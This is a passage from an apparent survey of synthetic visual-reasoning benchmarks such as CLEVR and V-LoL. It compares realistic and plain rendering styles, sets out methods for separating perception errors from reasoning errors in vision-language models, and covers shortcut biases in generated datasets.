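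This isn't a clean factorial experiment. PlainBG and VarBG have 20,000 images each, against 50,000 for ClevrTex, and CLEVR also differs in its shapes and sizes. The amount of data can't explain why GNM does so much better on VarBG than on PlainBG, since those two are the same size, but it could explain part of the gap between PlainBG and ClevrTex. (The table leaves out SPAIR* and another model, Slot Attention, because their published results for PlainBG are identical, which looks like a copying error.)

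Sophon's appearance tests are cleaner, because each one redraws the same points with a single change, but this means they can't reveal how changes interact. For example, they show that a black background is nearly harmless with red and blue points and that green and orange points are harmful on the usual gray, but not what happens with green and orange points on black.

Testing every combination takes more rendering as factors are added, and five factors with two settings each already need 32 versions of the test set. Two factors need only four versions, and rendering 2,000 symbolic scenes in all four would take about nine hours at CLEVR's old speed of 4 seconds per image. Using the same scenes in every version also ensures that no version has easier arrangements of objects than the others.

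Separating hard images from unfamiliar ones takes more work, because the researcher also has to vary the training images. With four versions, the researcher trains four models and tests each on all four versions, which gives 16 scores. Interactions also need larger test sets than simple comparisons. With 2,000 images per version and scores near 80%, the standard error of each score is about 0.9 points. If the four test sets are independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 1.8 points, so an apparent interaction of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance.

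## Realistic or minimalist: the choice of visual style

V-LoL's generator can draw the same train description as either detailed wagons with roofs and railings or a row of plain blocks. Anyone who builds a CLEVR-style pipeline faces the same choice for every object. There are good arguments for both styles, but the debate is confusing because "realistic" covers several different properties.

### What "realistic" covers

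An image can be realistic in one way and not in another:

| Property | CLEVR | ClevrTex | V-LoL trains, base scene | Kubric's scanned objects, dropped at random | A cartoon of a kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed objects | No | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Natural textures | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Natural lighting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Clutter | No | Background only | No | With many objects | Yes |
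| Familiar kinds of object | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plausible arrangement | No | No | Mostly | No | Yes |

A scene can be rendered realistically even if its contents are implausible, and the reverse is also true. ClevrTex can give a sphere a convincing brick surface and shadow, though brick spheres are rare in the real world. A cartoon kitchen with flat colors and no shadows can still have its cups on the counter, where a model would predict them to be.

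Texture, lighting and clutter mainly affect how hard it is to make out what is in a scene. Familiar objects and plausible arrangements also affect how much a model can guess without looking at the image. A generator can therefore make images look realistic without making the answers easier to guess, for instance by giving detailed objects random colors and positions.

Researchers can also simplify photographs one property at a time to find out which properties make them hard for models. One such experiment tested four methods that learn to find objects without labels. One of them, Slot Attention, scored 91.7 out of 100 on CLEVR images, 9.2 on video frames of household items and 0.8 on everyday photographs. The researchers had blacked out every background and kept only images with two to six objects, so neither the backgrounds nor the number of objects can explain the drop.

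Repainting each household item in its own average color raised Slot Attention's score from 9.2 to 39.2 and that of another method, IODINE, from 1.8 to 76.8. Filling in the dents and holes in the objects' outlines helped much less. Color variation within objects was therefore a large part of the problem, which fits the low scores on ClevrTex. Other factors must also have mattered, since Slot Attention still scored only 7.2 on the repainted everyday photographs. These were small networks trained on each dataset alone, so the results are weak evidence about current models.

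### The case for plain solids

Johnson and colleagues chose simple shapes for CLEVR so that more of the remaining errors would come from reasoning. This works only if the model can easily perceive simple images, and people are poor judges of that. *Decomposing Complex Visual Comprehension into Atomic Visual Skills for Vision Language Models* (Chae, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 basic skills in plane geometry that adults find trivial, such as recognizing parallel lines. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 75% of the handmade questions correctly.

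Newer models still make strange mistakes on plain images. Liu (2026), in *Seeing vs. Counting*, asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to list the connections in large grids of circles joined by straight lines. It missed 2.8% of the horizontal lines but only 0.8% of the vertical ones. When Liu rotated a separate set of grids by 90 degrees, the model mostly missed the lines that had become horizontal. Plain drawings remove some causes of perception errors, but researchers still have to measure how many errors remain.

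Plain solids also give a model little chance to use world knowledge, since a CLEVR cube, unlike a banana, has no usual color. Even with a plain style, though, a generator can introduce regularities of its own, as V-LoL's may do by using some colors only on short, closed cars. World knowledge can also be a legitimate part of vision. Someone who sees a handle sticking out from behind a box will infer that a mug is there, and a test with only cubes and spheres leaves out this kind of inference.

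The third argument is that plain scenes are easy to make and can be described exactly. CLEVR needs only three 3D models and two materials, while a scanned shoe takes more work to prepare and may have no single color. However, the exactness comes from keeping the symbolic scene. V-LoL's wagons are described as exactly as its blocks because their designers built them from parts that match the vocabulary.

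*PUG* (2023) describes how to make more lifelike images while keeping this control. Its developers used Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to assemble 3D environments and compile each one into a program that runs on a standard computing cluster. A researcher writes a scene configuration in JSON, a simple text format, and requests the image from Python. The developers used the system to make fixed image sets, but it could also render new images while a network trains. As with CLEVR, researchers know what is in each image because they specified it. Most of the extra work is probably in preparing the objects and checking that each question about them has one correct answer.

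### The case for realism

Many vision models learn mostly from photographs, so they may misinterpret a scene of floating shadows and shiny cylinders for reasons unrelated to the question. A low score would then understate how well they reason.

This argument is weaker for current vision-language models, which also train on diagrams, cartoons and computer graphics. For some content, the plain style is more familiar than a realistic one. Geometry problems, for example, usually appear as black lines on white paper, so rendering a triangle as neon tubes would make it more lifelike but less familiar.

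Another argument for realistic scenes is that a model that will work with photographs has to find the gray cylinder in a crowded kitchen, so a test without crowding omits much of what makes the task hard. This is a good reason to include realistic scenes but a weaker reason to use only them, because a single score on crowded kitchens would again mix failures to see with failures to reason. Whether scores on rendered kitchens carry over to photographs also needs a separate test on matched real scenes.

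Helff and colleagues call the synthetic look of V-LoL its main limitation. They also point out that V-LoL's images are unambiguous, while in real settings poor light or an obstruction can make an object hard to identify. Adding detail to the wagons would not introduce this ambiguity.

### Model trains against building blocks

Helff and colleagues compared the two styles by making one dataset of detailed trains and one of blocks, both labeled with the Theory X rule (a short, closed car, or a barrel somewhere behind a golden vase). They trained the systems on 1,000 images in one style and then had them label 2,000 new images in the same style. They found "a remarkably similar level of performance" on both.

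This suggests that the extra detail on the trains didn't make the attributes much harder to learn. In a related experiment with 1,000 images of trains, the three image classifiers scored between 84% and 90%, which left room for a difference to appear. But those scores varied by about two points between training runs, so the comparison could have missed a small effect. Two of the systems received the symbolic descriptions instead of the images, so the style could not have affected them.

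The comparison has three larger limits:

- The systems trained on the style they were tested on. The result doesn't show whether a classifier trained on blocks would recognize the same rule in trains, or how a model that had seen neither would do. The backgrounds in V-LoL show how much this can matter, because EfficientNet fell close to chance on backgrounds it had not trained on.
- The switch to blocks changes more than the amount of detail. A train's roof becomes the shape of the whole car, which takes up more of the image and may be easier to see. This could offset some other difficulty.
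- Car color looks much the same in both styles. A classifier that relied partly on color would get similar scores on both, even if it had trouble with roofs in one of them.

Helff and colleagues also don't say whether they rendered the same trains in both styles or sampled new ones. With 2,000 test images, the choice should make little difference.

### Image generators as renderers

Most recent comparisons use image generators instead of 3D software, because changing the style then takes only a few words in a prompt. But it is hard to keep the content fixed while the style changes.

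Chae and colleagues did this by giving the generator the outlines to follow. A program first drew each geometry diagram from symbols, so the correct answer was known. The rest of the process went like this:

1. A Canny edge detector, which marks places where brightness changes sharply, turned the diagram into a map of its lines.
2. A diffusion model, which makes an image by gradually removing noise, received this map and a written description of a style. An add-on called ControlNet made it follow the lines in the map.
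3. The program detected the edges in the new image and compared them with the original ones. Chae and colleagues used this similarity to filter the results.

This method roughly preserves where the lines are. It doesn't preserve color, so Chae and colleagues dropped the color questions, which often became unclear. The filter can also miss small losses. Suppose a diagram has 2,000 edge pixels and 20 of them form the square that marks a right angle. If the generator paints over the square, 99% of the edge pixels still match, but a question about the right angle may no longer have an answer.

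Chae and colleagues checked their images by solving 1,080 problems chosen at random from both the plain and the restyled sets, and got 99% right. The failures came from overlapping parts in some diagrams and from restyled images that had lost something essential, although they write that the restyled images lose no information.

Other researchers give the generator only a written description, which leaves more room for error. *GSM8K-V* (Yuan, Yan and colleagues, 2025) starts from 1,319 grade-school word problems. A language model split each problem into facts, such as an object and its number or price, and spread them over several scenes. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 then drew all 5,343 scenes. Trained annotators checked that the pictures contained the right quantities and everything needed to solve the problem, and had them redrawn until they did. People who saw only the pictures solved 91% of the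 problems. Some of their errors were probably slips, but others may have come from pictures that still don't show the problem clearly.

In *LaViSA*, Lee, Inadumi and Yoshino (2026) used pictures to settle the meaning of ambiguous phrases. In "a horse and a bird flying", for example, the horse may or may not be flying. They used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 to generate 1,503 pictures, one for each meaning. Two people then chose the meaning that best fit each picture, and their choices matched the intended meaning 92.9% of the time.

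Checks like these are necessary because a generated picture may not match its description, but the checkers will miss some errors. A score above 93% on LaViSA would be hard to interpret, because some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be due to faults in the pictures.

Image generators also make interventions harder. If a researcher changes "gray cylinder" to "blue cylinder" in a prompt and regenerates the image, the cylinder may move, and the lighting and other objects may change too. With a 3D renderer, the researcher can change only the color. The renderer can also output masks and depth maps, which image generators don't normally provide.

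### How style affects vision-language models

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024, scored 27.3%, 28.9% and 29.7% on word problems that Yuan and colleagues drew in three styles. Even if each score covers all 1,319 problems, its standard error is about 1.2 points, so these differences could be chance. They are also much smaller than the effect of using pictures at all, since GPT-4o solved 95% of the same problems as text. But a model that fails more than two-thirds of the problems in every style is a poor test of whether style matters. Better drawings may not help a model that can't work out from a series of pictures that someone bought five crayons.

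Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right meaning for 92.2% of the photo-like pictures and 83.4% of the cartoons. When it had to be right about every picture for a given phrase, it scored 84.3% on the photo-like pictures and 67.3% on the cartoons. Lee and colleagues suggest that models are better adapted to natural images because their training data contained more of them.

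The gap is too large to be chance, but each picture exists in only one style. DALL-E 3 may be worse at showing subtle differences in meaning as cartoons. Lee and colleagues report how often people agreed with the intended meaning for each type of ambiguity, but not for each style, so this explanation can't be ruled out. The cartoons could also include more of the harder types of ambiguity, but Gemini's scores ranged from 83% to 97% across the types, so the split would have to be very uneven to explain the whole gap.

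In the geometry test, all eleven models that Chae and colleagues tested on both plain and restyled diagrams scored 6 to 12 points lower on the restyled ones. GPT-4o fell from 55% to 43% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72% to 64%.

The two sets contain different problems, but the most obvious differences are too small to explain the drop. Leaving out the color questions could have lowered an average by at most about 2 points, even if a model had answered all of them correctly. Faulty images can't explain much either. If about a third of the 1,080 problems in the human check were restyled, and every failure was among them, about 3% of the restyled images would be faulty. So most of the drop probably comes from the models having more trouble with images that people can still read.

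Liu drew graphs (circles joined by lines) in four more lifelike styles: circuit boards, architects' floor plans, transit maps, and pucks joined by cords on a wooden desk. A program rendered every image from a known graph, so the ground truth is as exact as CLEVR's. The answer to each question is a count, such as the number of ways to keep just enough lines to connect all the circles.

The more lifelike drawings were harder to read. Liu had Gemini 3.8 Flash read each large graph twice, once upright and once turned by 90 degrees, and settle any disagreements by looking at close-ups. On plain grids of seven by seven or eight by eight circles, this method produced a perfect list of connections for all 48 graphs. On lifelike drawings of the same sizes, it did so for 35 of 48. The two sets contained different graphs, but the gap is too large to be chance. The model missed more horizontal lines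 than vertical ones in all four styles.

The styles differed from one another too. In the table, the first column of figures comes from 12 large graphs per style. The other two come from 30 questions per style about smaller graphs, which the models answered by writing a program:

| Style | Horizontal lines missed, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Correct answers, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Correct answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
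|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit board | 10.9% | 70% | 73% |
| Floor plan | 9.5% | 77% | 93% |
| Transit map | 6.5% | 93% | 23% |
| Desk scene | 2.4% | 93% | 90% |

The desk scene is arguably the most photo-like of the four styles, with a slanted view, shadows and camera noise, but Gemini 3.8 Flash missed the fewest lines in it. Transit maps were among the easiest for that model and by far the hardest for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The reason is unclear, because Gemini 3.1 Pro missed very few lines in the large transit maps. Each graph appears in only one style, and each style has only ten small graphs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between 23% and 90% is not.

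### Why the results differ

| Study | Styles compared | Had the models trained on each style for the test? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | Blocks and model trains | Yes | Little difference |
| Yuan and colleagues | Three styles of picture story | No | 2.4 points between best and worst |
| Lee and colleagues | Cartoons and photo-like pictures | No | Photo-like 8.8 points higher |
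| Chae and colleagues | Plain and restyled geometry | No | Restyled 6 to 12 points lower |
| Liu | Plain and lifelike graphs | No | 35 perfect readings of 48 instead of 48 of 48 |

Familiarity explains most of these results better than realism does. The models did better when a horse and a bird were shown in photographs and when a triangle or a graph was drawn in plain lines, which are the familiar styles for those subjects. In V-LoL, training made both styles familiar, and the difference almost disappeared. GPT-4o's scores on the picture stories aren't evidence either way, because it did badly in every style.

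The desk scenes fit less well. Cords between pucks are an unusual way to draw a graph, but Gemini 3.8 Flash read them better than it read transit maps, which are common. Perhaps the cords stood out better from the wood. The visibility of the important parts can matter more than realism or familiarity, and it can differ between two realistic styles.

None of these studies settles how much style matters, mainly because most of them also change the picture's content or clarity. With a CLEVR-style pipeline, researchers can keep the content the same by rendering every symbolic scene in both styles and comparing the answers scene by scene. Pairing the scenes also makes the comparison more precise. With 2,000 different scenes in each style and scores near 80%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points. If the same 2,000 scenes appear in both styles, and the style changes whether the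 model is right on 10% of them, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points. Keeping clarity the same takes more care, because researchers have to check that people can see the relevant parts equally well in both styles.

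## Telling failures of seeing from failures of reasoning

When a model does worse on a restyled diagram than on a plain one, it is probably having trouble seeing the diagram, because both versions require the same reasoning. A perfect-sight test checks this more directly by having the model answer the same question twice, once from the image and once from the symbolic scene used to render it. Errors the model makes with the symbolic scene can't be errors of perception, so researchers usually attribute the difference between the two scores to perception.

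### A worked example

Suppose a model has to count the metal objects in scenes with ten objects. It gets each object's material wrong 2% of the time, and it miscounts 10% of the time when it has every material right. The chance of getting all ten materials right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.817, so the model gets at least one material wrong in almost one scene in five. If every such mistake leads to a wrong answer, the model scores 0.817 × 0.90 = 73.5% from images, compared with 90% when it is given the symbolic scenes.

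A researcher can also run the test the other way round. The model writes down the symbolic scene it sees, and an ordinary program computes the answer. This removes the reasoning errors and leaves the perception errors:

| | The model works out the answer | A program works out the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the image | 73.5% | 81.7% |
| True symbols | 90.0% | 100% |

Perception errors lower accuracy by 16.5 points when the model does the reasoning and by 18.3 points when the program does. The figures differ because the model sometimes gets a material wrong and miscounts in the same scene, and correcting perception alone would not fix those answers. The gap is small here but can be large for weak models. If a model sees correctly half the time and, independently, reasons correctly half the time, perception errors lower accuracy by 25 points when the model does the reasoning and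 by 50 when the program does.

Compounding perception errors can also look like a failure to reason about complex scenes. With three objects per scene, the same model would score about 85% from images, and its score would fall steadily as scenes got more crowded, even though its reasoning hadn't changed. With symbols, its score would stay at 90%.

Real scores should drop less than in this calculation. Perception errors tend to cluster in scenes with heavily occluded objects, so more of the other scenes have none. Some errors also cancel out, and many questions depend on only a few of the objects.

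### What a list changes besides sight

The test relies on the assumption that replacing an image with text affects only perception, but text adds its own difficulties. If the list gives coordinates, finding everything behind the cylinder takes several multiplications per object, whereas someone looking at the image can see which objects are behind it. If the list states the relations instead, ten objects need 90 statements, and answering the question becomes a search through text. A model could do well with one format and badly with the other, so the estimate of how much perception matters would depend on the format used.

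Trying several formats for the symbolic scene helps, as does comparing the answers question by question. If a model often answers correctly from the image but incorrectly from the symbols, the text must be causing errors.

A list also separates the scene into objects for the model. To count the objects in an image, a model has to recognize, for example, that a gray strip beside a cylinder is part of a separate cube, and it has to avoid counting anything twice. With a list, it only has to count the lines. The difference between its scores on images and lists therefore partly reflects how well it keeps track of what it has counted, which many people would call reasoning.

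The hardest assumption to check is that seeing and reasoning are separate steps inside the model. A system built from a parser and a program has a point at which the scene description is complete, but a vision-language model may not have one.

### Relation networks

An early version of the test used CLEVR. Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, built a network that considers every pair of objects in a scene:

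answer = f( sum over all pairs of g(object 1, object 2, question) )

Here g is a small neural network that detects any relevant relation between two objects, and f is another that turns the total into an answer. For image input, a vision network divided the picture into a grid and treated each cell as an "object", even if it contained half a cube or bare floor. For symbolic input, each object was a table row listing its position, color, shape, material and size.

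The network scored 95.5% from images and 96.4% from symbols. Taken at face value, these scores mean that perfect perception removed only 0.9 of the 4.5 percentage points of error, so about four-fifths of the errors were failures of reasoning.

I would be a mistake to lean on that figure.

Santoro and colleagues trained one network on images and a larger one on symbols. The image network scored 96.8% on CLEVR's validation questions and 95.5% on its test questions, a bigger gap than the one between the image and symbol scores.

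The two networks may not have failed on the same questions. Santoro and colleagues suspected that the image network failed mostly when objects were heavily hidden or when the answer depended on precise positions. The other network received a table listing every object and its exact position, so its errors must have had different causes. The paper prints nine wrong counts from the image network, all off by one, which could result from either a single hidden object or a counting mistake.

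Another of their experiments kept the images the same and changed the questions. Each image showed six colored shapes. A standard network got over 94% on questions about one object, such as the shape of the gray one, but only 63% on questions that relate objects, such as the shape of the one farthest from the gray one. With the pairwise module added, it got over 94% on both. The standard network could clearly identify colors and shapes, so its low score on relational questions is better evidence of a reasoning failure. It may still have located objects imprecisely, since the single-object questions tested position only by asking which half of the image an object was in.

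### Systems that parse the image and run a program

In the system that Yi and colleagues built, a program computes the answer from a table of objects. This computation introduces no errors, so every wrong answer comes from misreading the image or the question. They trained the image parser on 4,000 scenes and varied the number of example programs that the question parser was first trained on. The system scored 99.8% with 270 examples, 89.5% with 180, and 74.4% with 90.

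Only the question parser had changed, so the 25-point drop came from misread questions. In a test that gave the system perfect vision, those misreadings would have counted as reasoning errors, even though the system's reasoning is exact.

*The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner* (2019) describes a system that needs no example programs, because it learns visual concepts and question parsing together. This reduces the annotation needed, but errors could be harder to trace if one part learns to compensate for the other.

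In *NePTune*, Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025) ran nearly the reverse of this test on the vision-language model InternVL2.5. In one setup, InternVL2.5 answered CLEVR questions directly. In the other, a language model turned each question into a Python program that queried InternVL2.5 for simple facts, such as whether the object in the red box was blue, and then combined the answers. Neither setup involved training on CLEVR.

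| Type of question | InternVL2.5 alone | With a program |
|---|---|---|
| How many? | 74.6% | 87.1% |
| Does such an object exist? | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| Compare two numbers | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Look up an attribute | 98.3% | 96.8% |
| Compare two attributes | 98.6% | 91.9% |
| All questions | 90.3% | 92.7% |

The program halved the counting errors, which suggests that many came from losing track of objects rather than failing to recognize them. But a separate detector located the objects for the program, so part of the gain may have come from better detection. Performance on attribute comparisons got worse, perhaps because the colored boxes drawn on the image interfered with questions about color.

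Even a perfect parser can produce the wrong symbols for the job. Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch (2026), in *Distilling Answer-Set Programming Rules from LLMs for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, describe a CLEVR object like this:

```
obj(0,129,121,rubber,green,cube,small)
```

The numbers 129 and 121 give the center of the object's bounding box in the image, not its position on the ground. Under CLEVR's rule, one object can be to the right of another on the ground but appear to its left in the image. An error-free list of this kind could therefore still lead to an answer that CLEVR marks wrong, so perception can be called perfect only with respect to a particular list.

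### Learning V-LoL's rules

V-LoL is harder in one respect, because the system has to discover the rule as well as apply it. Helff and colleagues tested the rule-learning programs Aleph and Popper on all three of their rules, once with correct descriptions of the trains and once with descriptions from a Mask R-CNN parser. This comparison isolates the effect of perception errors unusually well, because the two sets of descriptions share a format and differ only in the parser's errors.

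Both programs did better with true descriptions. With the parser's descriptions, Aleph still learned fairly reliable rules for all three tasks. Popper could handle the numerical rule but learned the complex one only from true descriptions. Aleph learned that rule with a parser of the same quality, so Popper's failure also depended on its low tolerance for errors. Subtracting one of Popper's scores from the other would wrongly attribute the whole failure to perception.

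After training on 1,000 images, the image classifiers did reasonably well on Theory X but much worse on the numerical and complex rules. Helff and colleagues conclude that these networks can identify attributes but struggle to reason about numbers. The evidence for the first claim is weak, since the researchers also trained a ResNet on 1,000 images to name the attributes directly and called its performance "unsatisfactory". The numerical rule may also depend on details that are harder to see, because it requires counting axles and loads, while Theory X involves car length, roofs and types of load.

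The classifiers also trained on only 1,000 images with one label per train, while the parser trained on 10,000 images with every attribute labeled. When trained on 8,000 images, the classifiers scored 97% or more on Theory X.

### Finding rules from symbols alone

Helff and colleagues tested the language models Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the train puzzle without images. They gave the models true descriptions of eight or 20 labeled trains and asked for a rule in Prolog. The rules scored about 50% on new trains, no better than guessing. Several scored almost exactly 50%, as a rule would if it gave every train the same label. These were not failures of seeing, because the models worked from correct descriptions. But many different rules can fit as few as eight trains, so even a perfect reasoner might have picked the wrong one.

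*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem. Its benchmark, SLR-Bench, counts any rule as correct if it fits every train in the prompt, and a program runs the rule to check. The benchmark has 20 levels, from basic to hard, with 50 test tasks each. Higher levels have longer rules and more trains.

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% |
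| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 97% | 71% | 20% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 99% | 83% | 63% | 38% |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% |

Models that reason at length before answering do far better on these tasks than conventional ones such as GPT-4o. GPT-5 mini solved 7% of the hard tasks at the lower effort setting and 38% at the higher one. It received the same symbols both times, so the gain came from more reasoning. Still, GPT-5 failed more than half of the hard tasks even though it received symbols and did not have to interpret an image. If it did equally badly on rendered images of the same trains, better vision would not fix those failures.

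These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. *ReaComp* (2026) reports that the scores of language-model methods drop sharply from level 11, while a symbolic solver still scores 30–50% on levels 16 to 20. GPT-5's 46% on the hard tasks is in the same range, so the gap between language models and the symbolic solver may depend on which language models are compared.

### Judging sight from what models write

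When a task has no symbolic version, researchers can look for perception errors in a model's written reasoning. *StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on three kinds of generated puzzle, with 300 images of each. Thirty people answered 20 of each kind.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the opposite face of a folded cube | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
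| Count the cubes in a tower, including hidden ones | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Count the connected gray regions in a 10 × 10 grid | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

Lin then asked the models to show their working on 30 puzzles of each kind. Of the 180 responses, 116 were wrong. An automatic classification attributed 72 of these errors to misreading or misreconstructing the image, 41 to faulty reasoning, and three to other categories.

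Separating failures of seeing from failures of reasoning by reading a model's written working is much less certain than using a perfect-sight test, because the working may not match how the model reached its answer. The categories also overlap, since working out which cubes must be hidden inside a tower takes both sight and inference.

Lin switched off extended reasoning in both models and gave GPT-5.5 the images at low detail, while the human participants could zoom in, so the scores are a poor guide to either model's best performance. Claude Sonnet 5 got 30% right on a smaller set of 30 grids when it showed its working, compared with 7.3% on the full set when it gave only an answer. GPT-5.5 did no better on the smaller set than on the full one, which suggests that the smaller set wasn't easier. Some of Claude's failures may therefore have come from having to answer without writing out its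 working. A perfect-sight test would be easy to add, because a 10 × 10 grid can be written as ten lines of zeros and ones.

In *IR3D-Bench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested perception more directly by asking more than 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to write out the symbolic scenes shown in CLEVR images. Blender then rendered each model's version for comparison. The paper's text and results table give different values for several scores, so the figures here come from the table.

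Most models listed the right number of objects and described them well, but put them in the wrong places. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, getting 55% of the spatial relations right, while GPT-4o got 30%. The rebuilt masks overlapped very little with the true ones, with an IoU of 0.11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.07 for GPT-4o.

Poor perception can't fully explain these results. If every pair of objects has one left-right and one front-back relation, placing the objects at random would get about half of the relations right. A score of 30% suggests a systematic problem, such as confusion about which way the axes point. Every prompt also gave the same camera position, although CLEVR shifts the camera slightly for each image. When GPT-4o could compare its rendering with the original and revise it ten times, its scenes became about as good as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, so at least some of the missing information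 was available to it.

### Seeing something without using it

An experiment with colored cubes shows that a model's answers can fall far short of what its vision system picks up. Researchers rendered objects made of 10 to 15 colored cubes from two opposite sides and asked how many cubes there were of each color. People got every count right 93.3% of the time. The best of 16 models, which included GPT-5, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, got every count right 7.2% of the time. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model the researchers examined more closely, did so 3.0% of the time.

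Most of the information about the cubes was reaching Qwen's language model, but the model hadn't learned to use it. To test whether Qwen could see the cubes, the researchers used a probe, a small network trained to read a particular fact from another network's internal signals. They applied it to the output of Qwen's vision system as it entered the language model, and the probe got every count right for 65.0% of the objects. When the researchers trained only the language part of Qwen on the same 800 examples, Qwen's own score rose to 68.6%.

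The researchers then gave the trained model something very close to a perfect-sight test, asking it which colors were most common in each object. It answered 35.0% correctly from the images and 74.2% correctly from its own earlier counts, given as text. For objects whose colors it had counted perfectly, it scored 40.8% from the images and 99.4% from the text.

Subtracting those last two scores would attribute 59 points to perception, even though the model had already counted the colors in those same images correctly and could pick out the largest counts almost every time. It failed when one question required both steps, and a perfect-sight test can't distinguish that failure from poor sight.

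When the same blocks appeared as separate flat tiles, the untrained Qwen got all the counts right 52.4% of the time. Treating gold and yellow as one color raised this to 89.8%, so most of the mistakes with tiles were about which tiles to call gold and which to call yellow. In the 3D images, the same change raised the score only to 6.0%.

### The binding problem

A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same colors and shapes as a blue cube beside a red sphere. A model that detects only which colors and shapes are present can't tell the two scenes apart. Matching the right attributes to the right object is called the binding problem. It quickly gets harder with more objects, because two colors and two shapes can be paired in only two ways, but three of each can be paired in six.

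A symbolic scene lists each object's attributes together, so a model given the scene doesn't have to work out which color belongs to which shape. The perfect-sight test therefore counts a binding error as a perception error, even if the model detected every color and shape.

Models seem to bind attributes to objects mostly reliably when they describe simple scenes one object at a time. In Liu and colleagues' results, InternVL2.5-38B scored between 99.8 and 100 out of 100 for color, size, material and shape. These scores measure how similar the model's words are to the correct ones, so a wrong color can still earn a high score. But if a wrong color earned 90, an average of 99.8 would mean that only about 2% of the colors were wrong. The same model got just 38% of the spatial relations right, so it was much better at attaching colors to shapes than positions to objects.

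The results for the colored blocks are less clear. Asking about one color at a time should help if a model counts correctly but assigns the counts to the wrong colors. It made almost no difference. Averaged over 12 open models, the count for a color that was present was right 33.2% of the time when the models were asked about each color separately and 32.5% when they were asked about all the colors together. The counts themselves were unreliable, and the errors compound across colors. If each count is right a third of the time, independently of the others, a model will get all six colors right for only about one object in 700.

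A CLEVR-style pipeline can test binding more directly by rendering pairs of scenes with the same colors and shapes in different combinations. A model that detects only which colors and shapes are present, not how they are combined, has no basis for giving different answers when asked for the color of the cube in each scene. It can therefore get at most one scene in each pair right, except by luck.

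## Right answers for the wrong reasons

The perfect-sight test helps explain a model's wrong answers, but a model's right answers can be misleading too. CLEVR's generator balances the answers and discards badly formed questions, and V-LoL's generator makes equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains, yet both leave shortcuts that let a model answer correctly without the intended reasoning. Symbolic scenes make these shortcuts easier to find, because a program can search the scenes for questions that have one, and a researcher can change a scene to remove a suspected shortcut and see whether the model still answers correctly.

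### Guessing from the question

Johnson and colleagues trained a small text network on CLEVR's questions without the images. It correctly answered about 60% of the yes/no questions about whether an object exists, and 42% of the counting questions. A program that always gave the most common answer for each question type scored 50% and 35%.

The 50% means "yes" and "no" are equally common, so the text network must have used clues in the wording. Johnson and colleagues suspect the clue was the length of the description. A scene is less likely to contain a large red cube than a red cube, so longer descriptions more often get the answer "no".

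Balancing the answers doesn't stop question length from being a clue. Suppose every scene has six objects with random attributes. A scene then contains something red 55% of the time but a large red cube only 12% of the time. If half the questions ask about something red and half about a large red cube, about two-thirds of the answers are "no". A generator can discard "no" questions until the two answers are equally common, but "yes" is then correct for 71% of the short questions and "no" for 79% of the long ones. A model that answers "yes" to short questions and "no" to long ones scores 74% without seeing the images. CLEVR's bias is weaker but probably arises in the same way, because one question family can contain both short and long descriptions.

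The counting bias exists mostly because small numbers are the most common answers, an imbalance the generator only partly corrects. The text network scores seven points higher than the simpler program, probably again because of description length, since longer descriptions match fewer objects.

The best network that Johnson and colleagues tested got 52% of the counting questions right with the images, only ten points better than the network that never saw them.

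Blind baselines are just as useful for current models. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), the source of the colored-cube experiment described earlier, covers 13 generated tasks. Always giving the most common answer to each task scores 36.7% on average, compared with 51.5% for the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 70.0% for people. In one task, models must decide whether an object has a column taller than a given height. The best model scored 90%, but a program that always gave the same answer would have scored 77%.

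### Guessing from the answer choices

Multiple-choice tests can also leak the answer through the options. Each puzzle in RAVEN, a 2019 dataset of generated matrix puzzles, shows a three-by-three grid of simple drawings with the last one missing. The model has to work out the pattern and choose the missing drawing from eight options.

RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the correct one. Suppose the correct option is a large black triangle, and two of the wrong options differ from it in size, three in shade and two in shape. Six of the eight options are then large, five are black and six are triangles, so a model can find the answer without using the grid by picking the most common value of each attribute.

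A later version, I-RAVEN, fixes this by building the options from a tree of choices. The generator picks three attributes and gives each two values, which makes eight combinations. If size is one of the attributes, four options are large and four are small, and the other two attributes are split evenly in the same way. Picking the most common value no longer helps, so a model that sees only the options should score 12.5%, the rate for guessing among eight.

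The order of the options can also give away the answer. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* removed the images from a multiple-choice task with a fixed layout, and one model scored 100% by always choosing the third option. Shuffling the options would have reduced that score to chance.

### Parts of the question that don't matter

A model can also answer correctly using the image and only a small part of the question. To measure how often this is possible, Johnson and colleagues computed an "effective question" for each question and image. This is the shortest version of the question's functional program that gives the same answer for that image.

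One of their examples is the scene described earlier, with a gray cylinder between a large brown cube and a small one. The question is "What color is the cube behind the cylinder?" Its program has seven functions:

```
query_color(unique(filter_shape(cube,
    relate(behind, unique(filter_shape(cylinder, scene()))))))
```

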